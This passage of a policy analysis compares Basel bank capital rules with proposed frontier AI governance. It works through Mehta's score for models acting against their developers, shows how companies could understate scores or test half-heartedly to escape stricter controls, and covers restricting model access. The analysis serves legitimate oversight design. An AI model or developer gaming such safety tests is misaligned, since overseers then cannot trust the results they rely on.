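Barr and Miller argue that the system is more accountable than it looks because the Committee's consultations and national rule-making strengthen each other. The Committee's published documents help outsiders take part in domestic debates, and objections raised there can change the Committee's text. Because a standard has no force until a country adopts it, legislators and the public get a second chance to stop or change it. Even the quarrels between American regulators helped, since they exposed disagreements that a single regulator might have kept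 private.

Barr and Miller also concede that most participants were large financial institutions, that following the process from outside is expensive, and that hearings are a weak form of control.

Feldman (2013), in *The Domestic Implementation of International Regulations*, attributes a more basic objection to the legal scholars Richard Stewart and David Zaring. They think the national stage comes too late, because regulators have already committed themselves abroad. American law requires an agency to publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them, and courts can strike the rule down if the agency doesn't properly explain why it rejected reasonable alternatives. But a regulator that changes an agreed text at home may lose credibility with its foreign colleagues, so it has a reason to reject awkward comments and then find a respectable explanation.

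Feldman tested this on the American rules that implemented the first two Accords, and found that regulators did not simply copy the agreed text. But he concluded that international agreements still influenced the process, sometimes illegitimately, and that courts should examine such rules more closely.

The European Parliament approved of much of Basel II, but it too regretted that the Accord had come about "without any form of democratic mandate" or parliamentary control. Its economic committee later put forward 887 amendments to the directive that would apply the Accord in the EU.

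Barr and Miller are more convincing on whether national rule-making is real, because the American changes to Basel II are hard to explain if the outcome was fixed in advance. But Verdier points out that a regulator that answers to its own legislature and banks may pay less attention to the banks, companies and consumers of other countries. Each change made to satisfy people at home also makes the standard less uniform, and uniformity was much of the reason for having a standard.

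### Countries that had no seat

Until 2009, most of the countries that adopted Basel standards had no part in deciding them. The Committee wrote the 1988 Accord for international banks in its member countries, but more than 100 other countries later adopted it. Barr and Miller say many had little choice, because the main financial centres, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed them to adopt it.

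The Committee gradually began to consult countries outside its membership. Sixteen of their supervisory agencies, some from developing countries, helped draft its general principles of good supervision in 1997. A liaison group that included developing countries later helped produce a simplified version of the Basel II standard method. But these countries could only advise on the rules, not decide them. Many told the Committee that Basel II was too complex for their supervisors and would push their banks into mergers with foreign ones.

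China and India initially refused to apply Basel II's capital rules. Chinese regulators kept a version of the 1988 ratio and adopted the parts of Basel II on supervision and disclosure. Because the standards were not binding, both countries could do this without leaving the system. They expected their banks to be at a disadvantage, since foreign competitors using internal models would probably need less capital. The four largest Chinese state banks began preparing to use internal models even though their regulator did not require it.

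Barr and Miller find it ironic that the closed process of the 1980s produced a standard that countries all over the world adopted, while the more open one produced rules that most banks in the developing world could not use. Consultation let more people comment, but large banks with sophisticated risk departments had the most to say, and the text grew to suit them.

China, India, Brazil and others gained a real say when they joined the Committee in 2009, because it decides by consensus. But the Committee had already settled the basic design, and Basel III kept much of it, including internal models. Most countries still have no seat. Many of them are small or poor, and have less power than China or India to write their own version of the rules.

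### The American fight over the final rules

The loudest dispute over a Basel standard began in July 2023, when American regulators proposed rules to carry out the last part of Basel III. Silicon Valley Bank had failed four months earlier, and the proposal covered banks with assets of $100 billion or more. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the work. He had written about the Basel Committee's accountability in 2006. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two, with Michelle Bowman among those opposed.

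Published estimates of how much the proposal would have raised capital requirements vary because they cover different groups of banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives an increase of 16% for all affected bank holding companies. News reports in 2024 gave about 19% for the largest banks alone, and later mentions of 20% appear to be this figure rounded up. Each figure is a percentage of the existing requirement, and the last column of the table applies it to a bank that had to hold $100 billion of CET1.

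| Plan | Banks in the estimate | Change in required CET1 | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | All affected holding companies | +16% | $116 billion |
| July 2023 proposal | The largest banks | About +19% | About $119 billion |
| September 2024 outline | G-SIBs | +9% | $109 billion |
| March 2026 proposals, with stress-test changes | The largest banks | −4.8% | $95.2 billion |

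Banks' trade associations bought television advertisements against the proposal and ran a campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame", after the industry's name for the final part of Basel III. They warned that home buyers, farmers and small businesses would pay more for loans. In December 2023 the chief executives of eight large banks criticised the proposal before the Senate Banking Committee. Some civil rights and housing groups also objected, fearing that higher risk weights on mortgages with small deposits would hurt poorer buyers.

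In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, told Congress that he expected "broad and material changes" to the proposal. Barr outlined a revised plan in a speech that September, which would have raised capital requirements for the G-SIBs by 9%, but the regulators never formally issued it. Donald Trump won the presidential election two months later. Barr gave up the supervision post in February 2025 but remained on the board, and Trump chose Bowman for the post.

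Bowman's replacement proposal came out on 19 March 2026 in three parts, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). The first would apply the rest of Basel III, mainly to the largest banks. The second would change the rules for most other banks, and the third would revise the surcharge for G-SIBs. The regulators said capital in the banking system would "modestly decrease" but remain much higher than before the financial crisis.

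In a statement that the Federal Reserve (2026) published a week earlier, Bowman argued that the existing rules encouraged mortgage and business lending to move to firms outside the regulated banking sector. This is a serious argument because the Basel standards don't apply to many of those firms. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also welcomed the replacement in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

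Barr voted against all three parts. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he calculated that they would lower the largest banks' CET1 requirements by 4.8%, including the effect of planned changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests. These tests estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession and help set its capital buffer. When he also counted a recent loosening of the leverage ratio, he found that required tier 1 capital at the American G-SIBs would fall by 6%, or $60 billion.

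Most of the 4.8% cut comes from lowering the surcharge, which Barr said would by itself reduce the requirement by 3.8%, or $33 billion. The American surcharge was higher than the Basel one, so the United States could cut it without breaking the international standard. Part of the cut comes from giving less weight to short-term borrowing from other financial firms, the kind of funding that disappeared in 2008. This borrowing had come to make up about 30% of the banks' scores, and the proposal would return it to the 20% the Federal Reserve had intended. Barr thought the higher figure showed that the problem was bigger than the board had believed.

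He also complained that the American proposal was weaker than the agreed Basel III text in more than 20 material ways. The most striking is that, for market risk, it drops the output floor and instead uses the result of the standard method as a cap.

Suppose a bank's only business is trading, and the standard method gives a capital requirement of 100. If the bank's own model gives 60, Basel III requires 72.5, while the American proposal would require 60. If the model gives 120, Basel III requires 120, while the American proposal would require 100. Under the American proposal, the bank would always get the lower of the two results. Barr feared that other countries would copy such changes and start a "race to the bottom".

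Barr was defending a policy he had led, but he and the regulators largely agreed on the direction of the change. The regulators called it modest and counted only the three proposals. Barr also counted the stress tests and the leverage ratio, which affect the same banks at the same time. His count gives a better picture of how much capital the banks would need.

Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) reported that large banks would press for further adjustments on 18 June, the last day for comments. The Federal Reserve voted six to one on 30 September to make the stress-test changes final, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The capital rules were still not final on 1 December, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to vote on them by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026),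 in *Bowman*.

### Did the banks' campaign decide the outcome?

The order of events suggests that the campaign and the election each had an effect. The planned increase for the largest banks fell from about 19% to 9% while Barr was still in charge, so opposition to the proposal must explain much of that reduction. The increase became a cut only after the election had put one of the proposal's opponents in Barr's post.

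The banks' victory in a noisy fight doesn't necessarily contradict Culpepper, because advertising doesn't prove that many voters cared. Bank capital may have stayed a minor issue for most of them even while it filled the trade press. Culpepper also noted in 2021 that companies were learning to fight in public. His example is a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax, where business associations jointly opposed the tax and described it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies, which helped turn public opinion against it. American banks made a similar argument about mortgages and small-business loans. They were also more united than British banks had been after the crisis.

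### How the EU and Britain responded

The EU and Britain slowed down well before Bowman's proposal appeared. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its final Basel III rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans as one reason. The EU postponed its market risk rules twice for much the same reason.

So far this supports only part of Barr's warning. European and British officials waited for the United States but did not abandon the rest of Basel III. The warning will face a harder test once the American rules are final. If the United States applies no floor to market risk models, European and British banks can ask for the same treatment, and their governments will have to decide whether to grant it.

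### Rules with few defenders

Few people outside banks and finance ministries followed the negotiations in the 1980s, which gave officials room to settle Japan's terms and the 8% minimum as they did. A public argument over either might have lasted for years. Low attention also meant that legislators in many countries did not have to vote on a rule that few voters would have given them credit for.

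Depositors and taxpayers gain most from bank capital rules, but few of them know the rules exist. In 2023, American banks took a simple message about the price of loans to the public, while regulators had to defend a proposal of more than a thousand pages whose main benefit was that a banking crisis might be avoided.

Regulators could act without a vote in Congress, which let Barr propose higher requirements and Bowman replace them with lower ones. Requirements that Congress wrote into law are harder to remove. The Collins Amendment, which Congress passed in 2010 while anger at the banks was still high, stops regulators from giving the largest banks lower minimum requirements than banks in general. In his dissent, Barr argued that the largest banks should keep calculating their requirements in two ways, partly because this ensures compliance with that law.

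## Who has proposed similar bodies or rules for AI?

Some proposals for AI copy an institution from finance, a committee of officials that agrees on standards for national governments to apply. Others copy finance's rules, which require a company that takes more risk to have more protection against it. Either can fail without the other. For example, the Basel Committee agreed on Basel II, but it let large banks underestimate their own risks.

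*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists financial standard-setters among the precedents that scholars have used, alongside bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. Stan Karanasios of the University of Queensland recommends the aviation and nuclear agencies as models, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026).

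### A stability board for technology

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) called for a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. Ian Bremmer heads Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman then ran Inflection AI. The board would look for ways AI could destabilise relations between countries, and would coordinate the response to a crisis.

Bremmer and Suleyman propose a body of experts, supported by national regulators and international standard-setters. It would also deal directly with the largest AI companies, which they compare to systemically important banks. They want these companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, a role banks do not have in the FSB, although governments would keep a final veto.

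Unlike the FSB, the board would also have the power to take down an extremely dangerous AI model that someone had published online, or to direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman say this authority would rest on government support, but they do not explain how the board would make an unwilling government comply. They mention that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. An order to take down such a model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

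Bremmer and Suleyman also want rules without gaps, because they think a single dangerous model from a badly governed country could harm everyone. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board have never come close to this, and some member countries still have not adopted parts of Basel III years after the deadline. If Bremmer and Suleyman are right about the danger, slow and uneven adoption would be more harmful in AI than in banking.

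A companion paper, Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), describes the financial bodies as operating "largely above normal politics and geopolitics". That may be true of the FSB's routine work, but bank capital rules have been subject to politics. Pressure from Congress helped produce the first Basel Accord, a German chancellor threatened to reject the second, and the American version of the latest rules changed direction after a presidential election.

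### A standards body backed by import restrictions

A month before Bremmer and Suleyman, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. (Lewis Ho, the first author, is not the Ho who studied compliance with the 1988 Accord.) The paper's eleven authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and to the United Nations agencies for telecommunications and civil aviation.

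Governments could run the organisation alone or with companies and other groups. It would write safety standards for the most advanced models and help countries apply them. It might also check compliance. In the lightest version, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter version, the organisation would review their laws and enforcement, and in the strictest, it would send inspectors to large data centres.

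Ho and colleagues are more specific than Bremmer and Suleyman about enforcement. Countries could refuse AI imports from places that the organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that the aviation agency has not certified. They could also limit access to AI technology or computing power to countries that take part. This resembles the threat that brought Japan and Germany into the 1988 Accord, and again only a country with a large market can make it. A ban on AI imports would also be harder to enforce than a ban on flights, because anyone can copy a downloadable model across a border without going through customs.

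Ho and colleagues could not settle whether the organisation should start with a few countries or many. A small group of countries with leading AI companies could act faster on urgent risks, but might find it harder to recruit others later. The Basel Committee's history is somewhat encouraging, because it began with a small group of rich countries and more than 100 others adopted its first capital standard, though many had little choice.

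### Newer proposals for institutions

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a July 2026 paper by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley, draws on Basel for both the institutions and the rules it proposes. Mehta proposes that each major jurisdiction appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches from AI companies and outside testers. The coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group with a response plan ready. In the United States, the agency that administers export controls could receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could evaluate them. Mehta acknowledges that neither has the power to demand such reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

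The international part of the proposal follows Basel closely. Countries would agree on minimum standards and apply them through their own authorities. A public "AI-Basel dashboard" would show each country's progress, countries would recognise one another's oversight, and export controls would discourage governments from staying out. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would achieve a lot, but does not specify who would sit on the body that writes the standards.

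Export controls would probably matter more than the dashboard, because the EU kept its exemption for derivatives even after the Basel Committee gave it a failing grade.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, used a national financial body as his model rather than an international one. He proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers and is funded by them. AI companies would provide most of the money. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A government agency would supervise the body, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

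Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI standards body, companies would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could sell it in the United States, wherever its developer was based. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, and asks whether an organisation that depends on their money would do so. The plan needs no international committee, because access to the American market would put pressure on foreign developers. Other governments would have to accept standards they had no part in writing, as most countries did under Basel I.

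Other heads of AI companies looked outside finance for precedents. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the Federal Aviation Administration. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations, partly so that countries at every level of development have a say. This is almost the opposite of a small club. The paper comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. A UN-centred system would avoid the complaint that a few rich countries write rules for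 everyone else, but it could slow decisions down by including many governments with no leading AI company to regulate.

A treaty would depart further from the Basel method, under which each country decides for itself what to do about a bank that breaks the rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one that would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of each model and its developer, and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

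### How Mehta turns capital rules into AI rules

Mehta's rules cover AI systems that companies use internally for research, testing and production. Companies often use their most capable models this way before releasing them, and most existing law applies only once a product reaches the market.

Basel III requires a bank to hold more capital if it has more risk-weighted assets. In Mehta's scheme, three scores determine a model's "buffer", the safeguards that the company must apply to it. These might include cutting the model off from outside networks, limiting the tools it can use or paying for an independent audit. The word "buffer" can mislead because bank capital absorbs losses, whereas Mehta's safeguards make harm less likely or limit its spread but don't pay for the damage.

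The first score, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much harm a model could do if it acted against its developers' intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen so far in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. Because the formula multiplies the three, a powerful model in complete isolation would score close to zero. But a company can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems, so Mehta sets a small minimum for R in the most capable models.

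The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. An hour gets less weight if the tester works for the company or cannot see inside the model. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

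Mehta also adapts the G-SIB surcharge to AI. A "systemically important AI institution" would be a company whose failure or compromise could seriously damage the AI industry as a whole, because of its models' capabilities, its computing power or the number of other systems that depend on it. Such a company would need larger buffers for its operations as a whole, regardless of how safe any single model looked.

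### Mehta's worked example

The paper's appendix scores a hypothetical system, Model X. About 400 researchers at a systemically important company use it, and it can add code to a pipeline that supplies the company's products. Mehta chose the thresholds for illustration and says a pilot would have to set real ones.

Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, within a range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, within a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The best estimates give

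3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so on this figure Model X would escape it. But Mehta uses the upper end of each range, so that a company that reveals less faces stricter rules:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵.

This puts Model X in the strictest tier. Mehta blames the wide autonomy range on the company's incomplete account of which tools the model can use, but that explains only part of the result. If the company proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70 and the range for reach stayed the same, the score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵. Settling reach at 0.15 would lower it to 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the company would gain more from showing how few systems the model can affect.

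The table shows the calculation for testing hours.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Testers from the safety institute would need another 1,030 hours to make up the difference with their existing access. With full access, they would need only 364, because all their hours would count in full, including the 80 they have already done. The weights therefore give the company a reason to give outsiders more access. But the company could reach 1,000 without any more outside testing by having nine of its own employees test the model for about a month. Mehta suggests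 discounting hours spent repeating earlier tests, which would make this harder.

Model X scores 0.62 for robustness against a required 0.75, because its behaviour becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Because all three of its scores miss their thresholds, the company would have to restrict the model's network connections and stop it adding code to the pipeline until an independent audit. The company could not give the model more users or tools, and would have to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsidered the tier.

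### What if the company underestimates one factor?

Mehta calls manipulation of the scores the most structurally important way the scheme could fail, and compares it to banks choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. In the example, very little manipulation would be needed. The next table applies different understatements to the cautious score.

| Understatement | ECAR | Strictest tier? |
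|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| One factor by 20% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| One factor by 22% | 4.97 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Autonomy and reach by 12% each | 4.94 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All three factors by 8% each | 4.96 × 10²⁵ | No |

The formula multiplies the factors, so it makes no difference which one the company understates. Compute would be the easiest to check. Reach and autonomy depend on judgement, and few people could confidently say that a reach of 0.25 was right and 0.195 was wrong. An error of 22% is realistic, since German banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower on loans where the estimates determined how much capital they needed.

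A bank that lowers its risk estimate slightly saves a little capital, but a company just above Mehta's threshold could avoid the whole tier by doing the same. That tier also includes the requirements of 1,000 hours of testing and 0.75 for robustness, and Mehta gives no figures for the lower tiers. Mehta argues that too little testing or poor robustness would raise the buffer regardless of ECAR, but this would help only if the lower tiers had demanding requirements of their own.

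Mehta proposes three defences, all based on the response to Basel II. Any trained evaluator would use standard tables to score autonomy and reach. Companies would publish both their own score and the standard one, so that outsiders could see the gap. Auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

The tables are meant to work like Basel's output floor, but Mehta does not say how far below the standard score a company's reported score could be. Basel's floor of 72.5% would be too lenient here. If the standard tables gave Model X a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵, the company could report 4.6 × 10²⁵ and leave the strictest tier. The tier would therefore have to depend on the standard score alone.

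A plain limit on computing would be harder to manipulate. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and Model X is far above all of them, whatever its autonomy and reach. Such a limit could back up Mehta's score as the leverage ratio backs up risk-weighted assets, by catching companies whose estimates are too favourable. But like the leverage ratio, it would treat safe and dangerous uses alike. Governments would also need to revise it often, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

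### A trigger for sudden progress

Supervisors usually decide when to raise Basel III's extra buffer for credit booms by looking at how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, is from its normal level. Mehta proposes an equivalent for AI, a Capability Surge Index, which would track how fast the combined ECAR of the systemically important companies was rising. It would also reflect results on standard tests of autonomous work and any models that reached preset danger levels.

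When the index rose, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten controls and explain its decision. Controls would loosen when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help them survive changes of government. The index would cover a past period of weeks or a few quarters. A single model that crossed a danger level could trigger stricter controls immediately.

The index has a weakness because ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced system in the industry. If every leading company made its models twice as autonomous in the same few months, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and ECAR would rise only to the extent that they had used more computing. The main part of the index would therefore miss the kind of industry-wide surge it is meant to detect, and the coordinator would have to rely on the test results.

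Mehta acknowledges large differences between banking and AI. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but AI capabilities have no equivalent of a balance sheet, and a central bank can't contain the damage with emergency loans if AI safeguards fail. Mehta also raises the objection that the scheme might import "the appearance of rigour" and falsely reassure people. In response, Mehta proposes testing the scores in a pilot, with exercises that simulate a stolen model or a sudden jump in capabilities. But those exercises would mainly measure how quickly and how well people respond, and would not show whether models with high scores are more dangerous than models with low ones.

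### Whether to start before governments agree

Mehta's scheme starts out roughly as complex as the Basel Committee's second Accord. The Committee's members had met regularly for more than a decade before they agreed on the first Accord, which used only a few fixed risk weights. They also knew what they were trying to prevent, because they had all seen banks fail. Governments have no similar agreement about which AI dangers are serious or how to measure them, and a detailed standard written now could commit them to the wrong measure.

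The two proposals from 2023 partly allow for this. Each includes a separate scientific body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to establish what experts agree on. Ho and colleagues warn that politics could hamper such a body and that AI may advance too fast for it to keep up.

Agreement among governments would also not restrain the criminals or terrorists who pose some of the worst AI dangers, because they would ignore any standard. Capital rules, by contrast, apply to banks that want to keep their licences. A standard could still oblige companies to make their models harder to misuse. But if it took as long to negotiate as Basel I, companies would release several generations of models before it applied.

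Mehta and Hassabis both propose the usual compromise of starting with a voluntary system. This would train staff and produce tested procedures that a later law could adopt. Mehta also warns that a less well-meaning government could inherit the reporting system and use it to spy on companies or punish those it disliked. Mehta's paper therefore recommends legal limits on how officials may use the reports, and an expiry date after which the system would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

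## Which features could carry over to frontier AI?

Governments could copy some features of the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) without the rest. A secretariat and a small group of important countries would be fairly easy to set up for AI. The two features that did most to make the capital rules work are the hardest to reproduce: officials who could turn an agreed text into law, and a number that meant roughly the same thing in every country.

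| Feature | In finance | Nearest thing in AI, late 2026 | Could it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club covering most of the market | Group of Ten supervisors, later 28 jurisdictions | Ten-member network of testing institutes, without China | Yes, but it needs China |
| Members who make rules at home | Central banks and supervisors | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Only where legislators grant the power |
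| One comparable number | Capital ratio | Test scores; computing used in training | Not yet |
| Control of market access | New York and London in 1987 | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Published peer review | Grades for each member's rules | Joint tests of the same model | Yes, for testing methods |
| Permanent secretariat | Staff at the Bank for International Settlements | Britain as the network's coordinator | Yes |
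| Revision over decades | Three Accords since 1988 | A first testing guide | Yes, but much faster |

### A small club

Frontier AI is even more concentrated than international banking was in the 1980s. When President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact in September 2026, he had met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Most of their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese. Rules that only the United States and China applied would therefore cover most frontier companies.

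The closest thing to a Basel Committee for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name in December 2025 and described the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

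China's absence matters for the same reason that Japan's would have mattered in 1987, when most of the largest banks were Japanese.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three possible groups of countries. The first consists of the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by the EU and ten mostly rich countries.

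| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Broad worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

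These ratings are Fort's judgements, and the groups could work in parallel. Fort assigns safety thresholds to the Seoul signatories because these depend on how much risk a society will accept, and like-minded countries can agree on that more easily. But China's absence would also do the most harm on thresholds, because American companies would complain that the rules handicapped them against Chinese rivals, as American banks once did about Japanese banks. Incident plans look like a better first subject for the United States and China, since neither country's companies would lose business by having them.

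### Members who can make rules at home

Most of the institutes in the network can test a model and publish advice, but cannot order a company to do anything. The European Union is the main exception, because its AI Office administers a binding law. The network helps its members exchange knowledge and agree on good practice.

The American member matters most because most frontier companies are American. It is a small division of the Commerce Department that started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an executive order in late September had made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI.

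The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements cover most of the leading American companies, but no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that, without one, a bigger budget might not give the centre the authority to do its job.

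The centre's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

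The White House has taken more control of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News reported that by November former officials were saying the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings, while other people hope the centre will gain prominence and money.

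Officials with influence over the president might be able to commit the United States to more than an obscure agency could, but the next president could drop those commitments just as easily. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, could keep working on bank capital through several changes of government because it had its own legal powers and income.

The network of AI institutes resembles the early Basel Committee in its lack of ambition. But most of the Committee's members already supervised banks, so when they later wanted a common rule, they could apply it. Most AI institutes would need a new law before they could do the same.

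### Why AI has no capital ratio

A capital ratio is one sum of money divided by another. It starts from audited accounts, and losses on mortgages and bonds can be added together because both are measured in money. The risk weights are much less reliable, as the German banks' low estimates showed. But even a bad estimate of default risk can eventually be checked against how many borrowers default.

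AI has no common unit of this kind. The basic measure is a capability evaluation, in which testers score a model on a set of tasks to find out what it can do, especially anything dangerous. Nobody knows how to add a score for hacking to a score for chemistry, or how many points on either equal a given amount of danger.

The same test can produce different results when different institutes run it. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results.

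| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Singapore's first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore's first result implied that the model got about 10% of the problems wrong, nearly three times the American figure. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how long the model's answers could be. After they aligned those settings, Singapore's score rose almost to the American level.

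The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team told Llama to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. No team had made a mistake, but a rule covering every model that scored at least 80 would have applied to Llama in the United States and not in Britain or Singapore.

These were harmless skills, and no money depended on the scores. If a high score on a test for dangerous abilities brought stricter rules, the developer would have a reason to test half-heartedly, much as banks had a reason to underestimate their risks. The reliability of such a test therefore depends heavily on capability elicitation, which means finding the instructions and settings that bring out what a model can do.

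### What the network's guide settles

The network's first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers this problem at length. It advises testers to experiment on two to five questions, refine their instructions on most of the rest, and hold back 20% to 30% for the final score. A tester who adjusts the instructions and reports the score on the same questions may measure how well the instructions fit those questions instead of the model's ability. The guide also says testers should record how much reasoning they allowed the model, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's computers ran it, since the same model can perform differently on different services.

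An international rule would also have to specify how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a hacking task, and each attempt is independent. If the tester allows ten attempts and counts at least one success as a pass, the model will pass about 65% of the time. If it has to succeed in more than half of the ten attempts, it will almost never pass. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the 65%, while a company that wants to rely on the model for routine work cares about the 10% average or how often the model succeeds in most of its attempts.

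The guide covers only tests that a computer can mark automatically, and mostly assumes that the tester uses an existing set of questions. It leaves out tests of AI agents (which use tools and carry out long tasks), attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. The guide can therefore help two institutes get the same number, but it does not specify what number should concern them. The 1988 Accord, by contrast, specified both how to calculate the ratio and the 8% minimum.

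### Tests that stop working

Capability tests can also become less useful over time. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a test is "saturated" and can no longer show which model is more capable. The three institutes acknowledged that at least two of the tests in their 2024 exercise were probably saturated. A test can also lose its value if its questions end up in a model's training data, because the model may then remember the answers.

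Testers can protect questions by keeping them secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a platform that grades models on unreleased data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). But outsiders can't easily check a result when the questions are secret, whereas anyone can read the Basel rules and a bank's published accounts. As a compromise, Canada's institute has suggested that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details and anything that would spoil the test (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

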